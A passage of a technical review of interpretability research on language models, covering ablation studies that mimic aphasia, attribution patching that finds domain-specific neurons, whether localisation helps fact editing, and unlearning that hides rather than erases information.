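In a follow-up test, the researchers restored one head at a time while the model read the prompt. In a typical set, 83 per cent of the heads undid the effect when restored. The third step of the search makes this likely, because it keeps only heads whose restoration would bring the probability down to 0.5 or less. More surprisingly, the classifier labelled 80 per cent of the answers written with one head restored as scrambles and only 13 per cent as normal speech.

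This is different from finding a site, a part whose loss is enough to cause the symptom. Restoring one head while the rest of the set stays ablated usually replaces the Broca-like or Wernicke-like speech with a different kind of failure, so the loss of any single head cannot explain the symptom. The heads also aren't simply backups for one another, because restoring a backup should bring back normal speech. The type of symptom therefore depends on the exact combination of missing heads, and none of them can be called the place for grammar or for meaning.

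### Searching until a symptom appears

GPT-2 XL, one of the 11 models, has 1,200 attention heads and therefore 2¹²⁰⁰ possible sets to ablate. Even a search that tries a tiny fraction of them may find one that raises a single answer's score above a classifier's threshold. That set may not produce the same type of aphasia when the model answers another question.

The sets found for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia produced their target type in only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts. Across all 54 successful sets, the typical number of short questions answered correctly fell from 8.5 to 4 out of 15. So the search found damage that impairs language generally, but the particular type of aphasia was specific to the prompt used in the search.

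Two other results support this reading. The Broca and Wernicke sets for the same model and prompt typically shared 54 per cent of the smaller set's heads, about three times as many as expected by chance. The effects were also fragile, since removing a randomly chosen direction from the damaged model's activity undid 50 or 51 of the 54 effects, mostly by scrambling the answer. A useful control would be to run the same search for a style that no brain damage causes, such as the style of a legal contract, and see how often it succeeds.

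Picking the best match from many comparisons creates a similar problem. When Roll and colleagues compared the symptoms of damage to each matrix with each type of aphasia, the closest match was between key matrices and anomic aphasia, which mainly causes trouble finding words. Their similarity was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match, and no other match remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. But the symptoms of damage to key matrices also had a similarity of 0.70 to those of people without aphasia, so even this match isn't very specific.

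Adding a direction to a model's activity produced the target type of aphasia on new prompts more often than ablating sets of heads. To find the direction for each type, the October researchers ran transcripts from patients and from people without aphasia through the model, then subtracted its average activity for people without aphasia from its average for patients. When they added this direction to an intact model, the classifier found the target type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts. When they ablated the sets of heads in the same models, it found the target type in 1 of 139.

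The answers also looked different to experts depending on which direction the researchers had added. With the Broca direction, at least one of two experts labelled 44 of the 76 answers Broca-like and 9 Wernicke-like. With the Wernicke direction, at least one expert labelled 13 of the 77 answers Broca-like and 44 Wernicke-like.

This is closer to electrical stimulation than to a lesion. It shows that the direction is enough to make the model write in a certain style, not that the model has lost a function. An intact model may be able to imitate aphasic speech because it can represent how such speech differs from ordinary speech. The two directions also overlap heavily, with typical cosines between 0.79 and 0.90.

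### Errors on the same pictures

Picture naming allows a more detailed comparison, because researchers can check which pictures a patient and a model get wrong. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports that damaging a model that handles images and text can reproduce the mix of errors individual stroke survivors make. Errors that sound like the right word, such as "mat" for "cat", were a partial exception, because the model made far fewer of them than some patients do.

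A model could match a patient's mix of errors while failing on different pictures. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) tested whether a damaged model fails on the same pictures as patients do, using 88 patients and 175 pictures. They damaged LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model, by adding random noise to the weights in one layer at a time. They did this in each of 40 layers, for ten proportions of units and ten levels of noise, which produced 4,000 kinds of damage.

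Yang and colleagues predicted that the model would make some errors on the same pictures as patients, but not errors that depend on the sounds of words, because it produces pieces of written text and has no system for speech sounds. For each kind of response, they ranked the pictures by how often it occurred and correlated the model's ranking with the patients'. The correlation was 0.50 for correct answers and between 0.32 and 0.44 for five kinds of error, including wrong words with a related meaning. It was only 0.11 for words that sound like the right one and 0.08 for invented words unrelated to it.

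These results fit the prediction, but less clearly than they first appear to. The 95 per cent intervals overlap, running from 0.17 to 0.46 for errors of meaning and from −0.04 to 0.26 for sound-alike words. The team also already knew from its earlier work that the model made few sound-alike errors. Invented words that resemble the right one had a correlation of 0.35, although these errors seem to depend on sound too. Yang and colleagues suggest that such errors are most likely on items whose meanings are harder to retrieve.

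The search problem is smaller here because the main correlations average over all the kinds of damage instead of using the best one. In a separate test, the model's results helped predict how hard patients would find pictures that the researchers had held back, with a correlation of 0.30. Before the damage, the model's ranking of correct answers had a correlation of only 0.13 with the patients', so the damage made the model more like them.

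Even so, when failures to respond are left out, the patients' most common type of error on a picture never matched the model's. Both had trouble naming pictures such as a stethoscope and a microscope, perhaps because these words are less common. Almost any damage might make rarer words harder to produce. The results do little to locate naming within the model, because the correlation for correct answers was 0.51 at the best layer and 0.50 for all 40 layers together.

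## Language-model neurons sorted by the tasks they serve

The best evidence that language models keep different functions in different places comes from undamaged models doing ordinary tasks. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for the neurons behind 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks cover four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain:

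- language (8 tasks), such as making a verb agree with its subject
- formal reasoning (20 tasks), including arithmetic, logic and computer code
- physical reasoning (9 tasks), such as judging whether an object will float
- social reasoning (9 tasks), such as working out how someone feels after losing a competition

Tasks in the same domain tended to depend on the same neurons, while tasks in different domains mostly did not. The link to the brain is partly a hypothesis, because researchers have not scanned people doing many of these tasks.

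### Attribution patching

Each item in a task is a pair of prompts that differ slightly and have different right answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". To find the neurons responsible, a researcher could give one neuron at a time its value from the other prompt and see how the answer changes. But these models have over a million feed-forward neurons, so Han and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once:

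1. Run the model on both prompts and record each neuron's activity at the last token before the answer.
2. Subtract the logit for "is" from the logit for "are" to measure how strongly the model prefers the plural verb.
3. Calculate each neuron's gradient, which is how quickly this preference changes as the neuron's activity changes.
4. Multiply the gradient by the difference between the neuron's two activities.
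5. Add up the results for all the pairs in the task, and rank the neurons.

The table shows three invented neurons.

| Neuron | Activity for "keys" | Activity for "key" | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |

Attribution patching gives neuron A a nonzero score because it responds to the plural and influences the verb. Neuron B responds to the plural but doesn't affect the verb, so it scores 0. Neuron C influences the verb but is equally active for both prompts, so it also scores 0, even though the model might fail without it. Attribution patching therefore finds neurons that make the model favour one answer over the other, which may be only some of the neurons the task requires.

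The gradient is also reliable only for small changes. If a neuron's influence levels off as its activity rises, the multiplication gives the wrong answer, so the estimates need checking with real ablations.

### Overlap and ablation

For each task, Han and colleagues listed the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest attributions, or between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of neurons on both divided by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains, with an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

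They then ablated the neurons on one task's list while the model did another task, setting each neuron to its value on the partner prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not. The table gives the results for each domain.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss from ablating the domain's own neurons | Loss from ablating other domains' neurons | Loss its neurons cause in other domains |
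|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 3.7 | 2.0 |

This test tried every list of neurons on other tasks, which Wang, Sun and colleagues' test of OLMoE's experts did not do. The results show a clear double dissociation between language and formal reasoning. The lists from other domains are also a stricter control than random neurons, because they are the same length, come mostly from the same layers, and matter for some task.

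The effect is less uniform than the average of 25.9 suggests. Formal reasoning accounts for 20 of the 46 tasks but about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs, and it has the largest losses. Weighting the four domains equally reduces the average to 19.1. In social reasoning, the difference between ablating the domain's own neurons and ablating other neurons was not statistically significant.

### GPT-2 and shared vocabulary

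Tasks in the same domain also resemble each other on the surface, since physical tasks mention objects and social tasks mention people and feelings. Han and colleagues checked whether this could explain the overlap by repeating the analysis with GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. Overlap was still higher within domains than across them, but the effect was about half the size of the weakest one in the large models (0.37 against 0.68 standard deviations). Without the language tasks, the effect in GPT-2 small dropped to 0.17.

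So similar prompts are not enough to produce the full pattern. But GPT-2 small is also hundreds of times smaller than the other models, and it usually gave the same answer to both prompts in a reasoning pair. A closer comparison would use an early training checkpoint of one of the large models, saved before that model could do the tasks.

Another control grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. The best measure of similarity, which compared the meanings of whole sentences, produced groups whose agreement with the four domains was 0.39, half that of the groups based on neuron lists. Belonging to the same domain still predicted a higher overlap between neuron lists after the researchers adjusted for this similarity, though less strongly than when they adjusted for the simpler measures.

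The prompt format may matter too. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a new case. Only three of the nine social tasks use a similar template, and social reasoning had the weakest results. Comparing those three with the seven physical tasks would show how much of the overlap comes from the template.

### Units that respond to sentences

An earlier search used activity alone. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used a "localizer", a neuroscience test that compares responses to two sets of stimuli. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and selected the 1 per cent of units that responded most strongly to the sentences relative to the non-words. Each unit was one number in the residual stream after a layer, not a feed-forward neuron.

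Setting these units to zero badly damaged language in all ten models. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B produced "fool" over and over, but after losing the same number of random units it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Localizers for reasoning and for thinking about other people's beliefs, however, found specialised units in only three and four of the ten models, respectively.

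Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, followed this up in 16 models with up to 90 billion parameters. Ablating the selected units did no more harm than ablating random ones. On one mathematics test, ablating the least active units did significantly more harm. Ablating units selected for mathematics harmed performance on the social tests more than ablating units selected for social reasoning.

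Attribution patching may have worked better because it also accounts for whether a neuron's activity affects the answer. A localizer would select neuron B in the table as readily as neuron A. But the studies also differ in other ways. The social localizer used only ten stories of each kind, and the mathematics localizer compared hard and easy sums, which covers little of mathematical reasoning.

The two approaches also lead to different conclusions about whether a model can reason without its language units. AlKhamissi and colleagues say that a model that loses them cannot do any task presented in words, whereas people with aphasia may still be able to calculate. Han and colleagues found that ablating language neurons barely affected reasoning. Both can be right, because their methods select different units. Comparing sentences with non-words finds units that help a model read at all, while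 comparing a pair like "keys" and "key" finds those that affect which of two verb forms it produces. A neuron that matters equally for both prompts, like neuron C, would not be on Han and colleagues' lists.

### How much lies outside the lists

Longer lists are less specific. The table shows the average overlap in all six models and the accuracy lost in one of them, Qwen2.5-32B, with the four domains weighted equally.

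| Neurons on each list | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Loss within domains | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Han and colleagues conclude that specialisation is concentrated in the highest-ranked neurons, and note that longer lists will overlap more by chance. But two random lists, each containing 5 per cent of the neurons, would overlap by only 2.6 per cent, so chance explains little of the increase. The loss within domains also more than doubles as the lists grow from 0.1 to 5 per cent, so neurons outside the short lists contribute a good deal, and those neurons are less specialised.

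The type of ablation matters even more. Replacing a neuron's activity with its value from the partner prompt, a dose of −1 in Ahmad and colleagues' terms, supports the wrong answer instead of just removing information. When Han and colleagues replaced the neurons' activity in Qwen2.5-32B with its average, the loss within domains fell from 18.3 points to about 4.5. Replacing it with zero gave a loss of about 5. Losses across domains averaged under one point with either method, so the effect was still selective. But the model kept most of its performance without these neurons, either because other neurons were already contributing or because backup components compensated.

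The experiment therefore shows that some neurons selectively influence one domain, and that removing them does modest, selective harm. It does not show that these neurons alone are enough to perform any task. To test that, a researcher would have to keep only the neurons on a list working normally.

In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) ran a test of this kind on connections between components, in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used a refined form of attribution patching to select the top 2.5 per cent of connections for one task. Then they ran the model on another task, keeping the original values on those connections and using the partner prompt's values on the rest. For example, if the preference for the right answer is 4 on the original prompt, −4 on the partner and 2 in the mixed run, the connections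 preserve (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 75 per cent, of the difference.

Connections for sums in digits also worked fairly well for sums in words, but connections for arithmetic did little for grammar, and vice versa. Even two similar tasks, finding the part of a sum to calculate first and finding the main word of the innermost phrase in a sentence, did not share a mechanism. This test of sufficiency, rather than ablation, supports Han and colleagues' division between language and formal reasoning. It does not cover the divisions between formal, physical and social reasoning.

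### What overlap can and cannot show

An overlap of 12.9 per cent is low for tasks that supposedly share a system. Two lists of 2,000 neurons with that overlap have about 460 in common, so more than three-quarters of each list is absent from the other. Yet ablating the neurons on one list often does considerable harm to the other task. The shared neurons may be especially important, which a researcher could check by ablating the shared and unshared neurons separately.

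A domain's average also combines closely related tasks with distantly related ones. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found shared units for several kinds of grammatical agreement, but Han and colleagues' language tasks also include naming the category that sapphires belong to, which has little to do with agreement.

The 3.0 per cent overlap across domains amounts to about 120 shared neurons in lists of 2,000, whereas random lists would share about two. Important neurons are concentrated in certain layers, which raises the number expected by chance, but probably not to 120. Some of the shared neurons may do general work, such as choosing between two answers in the prompt. Kisako and colleagues warn that a few shared connections can support several tasks, so low overlap is not strong evidence of independence.

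Neuron lists can also fail to show that two tasks share a direction. Suppose the arithmetic and physical lists have no neuron in common, but a neuron on the first adds 2 × (1, 1) to the residual stream and a neuron on the second adds 3 × (1, 1). Both neurons write along the same direction, so deleting that direction could impair both tasks. The reverse occurred in Saha and colleagues' recurrent networks, which used the same neurons for two functions but separated the functions by direction. Han and colleagues did not test directions or attention heads, so their results do not show how separate the domains are in the rest of the network.

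### Editing a fact where it is stored

If localisation is correct, it should help people change a model. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact by causal tracing, which works as follows:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and record the probability of "Seattle" (0.923).
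2. Add random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle", which lowers the probability to 0.001.
3. Keep the noise, but restore the original outputs of a few neighbouring feed-forward layers at one token.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns. If it rises to 0.462, half has returned.

Layers that restore more of the probability should contain more of the information about the fact. Hase and colleagues then used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of a single feed-forward layer, to make the model give a chosen false answer. For 652 facts, they compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for the same fact and layer.

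In layer 6, where people normally apply ROME to this model, the correlation was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

ROME's average success was above 96 per cent in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But this can't be the whole explanation. When they tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, the choice of layer accounted for much less of the variation, 58.5 per cent on average, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

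They suggest that an edit to one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. A fact may therefore be stored in one place but be easy to change in many others. This evidence covers only simple facts, a limitation that *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes in most work on editing.

A successful edit is also weak evidence that a function is located where the edit was made. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a standard method, changing the heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones worked much better than changing random heads. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did just as well as the selected ones, and both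 worked about as well as training the whole model. Editing a single head was also enough for five of the 24 heads they tried individually.

A trained edit can add new behaviour almost anywhere, so its success is weak evidence of what the heads did before. This objection applies less to the ablations by Han and colleagues, who used values that the model produces on another prompt and did not train them to have an effect. The same procedure also did little when they applied it to another domain's neurons.

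### Hiding information and erasing it

Localisation may matter more when the goal is to remove information permanently. A model can stop giving an answer while the information is still in its weights, and further training or a clever prompt may bring the answer back. Hase and colleagues measured how edits changed the model's answers, which does not show whether the original information remained in the weights.

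In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) put information in known places in language models so that they would not have to guess where it was. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group could change only that group's own 5 per cent of the weights, chosen at random. They then tried to make the models forget some of the people. Leading methods suppressed the answers but mostly missed the right weights, and the details could resurface. A simple method applied to the right weights erased the details well and made them much harder to recover.

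Boglioni and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues, and *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), as evidence that targeting the weights a localisation method selects does not explain an edit's success. These failures may be due to the localisation methods, since knowing the true location did help in LACUNA. However, ordinary training, unlike LACUNA, does not confine a fact to 5 per cent of the weights. LACUNA also chooses those weights at random, which leaves no pattern of layers or neurons to find and makes the test unusually hard for existing methods.

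For facts that models learned in ordinary training, *Robust Knowledge Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* reports that restricting changes to components with a known role in recalling facts made forgetting more robust and reduced side effects. Which components matter may also change as the model is trained, so *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns against relying on a fixed map of them. It finds that gradient-based methods are better at identifying some of the components that will matter after training.

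Knowing how well functions are separated may be as useful as knowing where they are. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and the three forgetting methods the same. With every method, models with less entangled representations forgot the target information with less damage to the rest. Han and colleagues' overlap scores might therefore help predict which abilities are at risk when someone removes another, even if they don't identify the best place to make the change.
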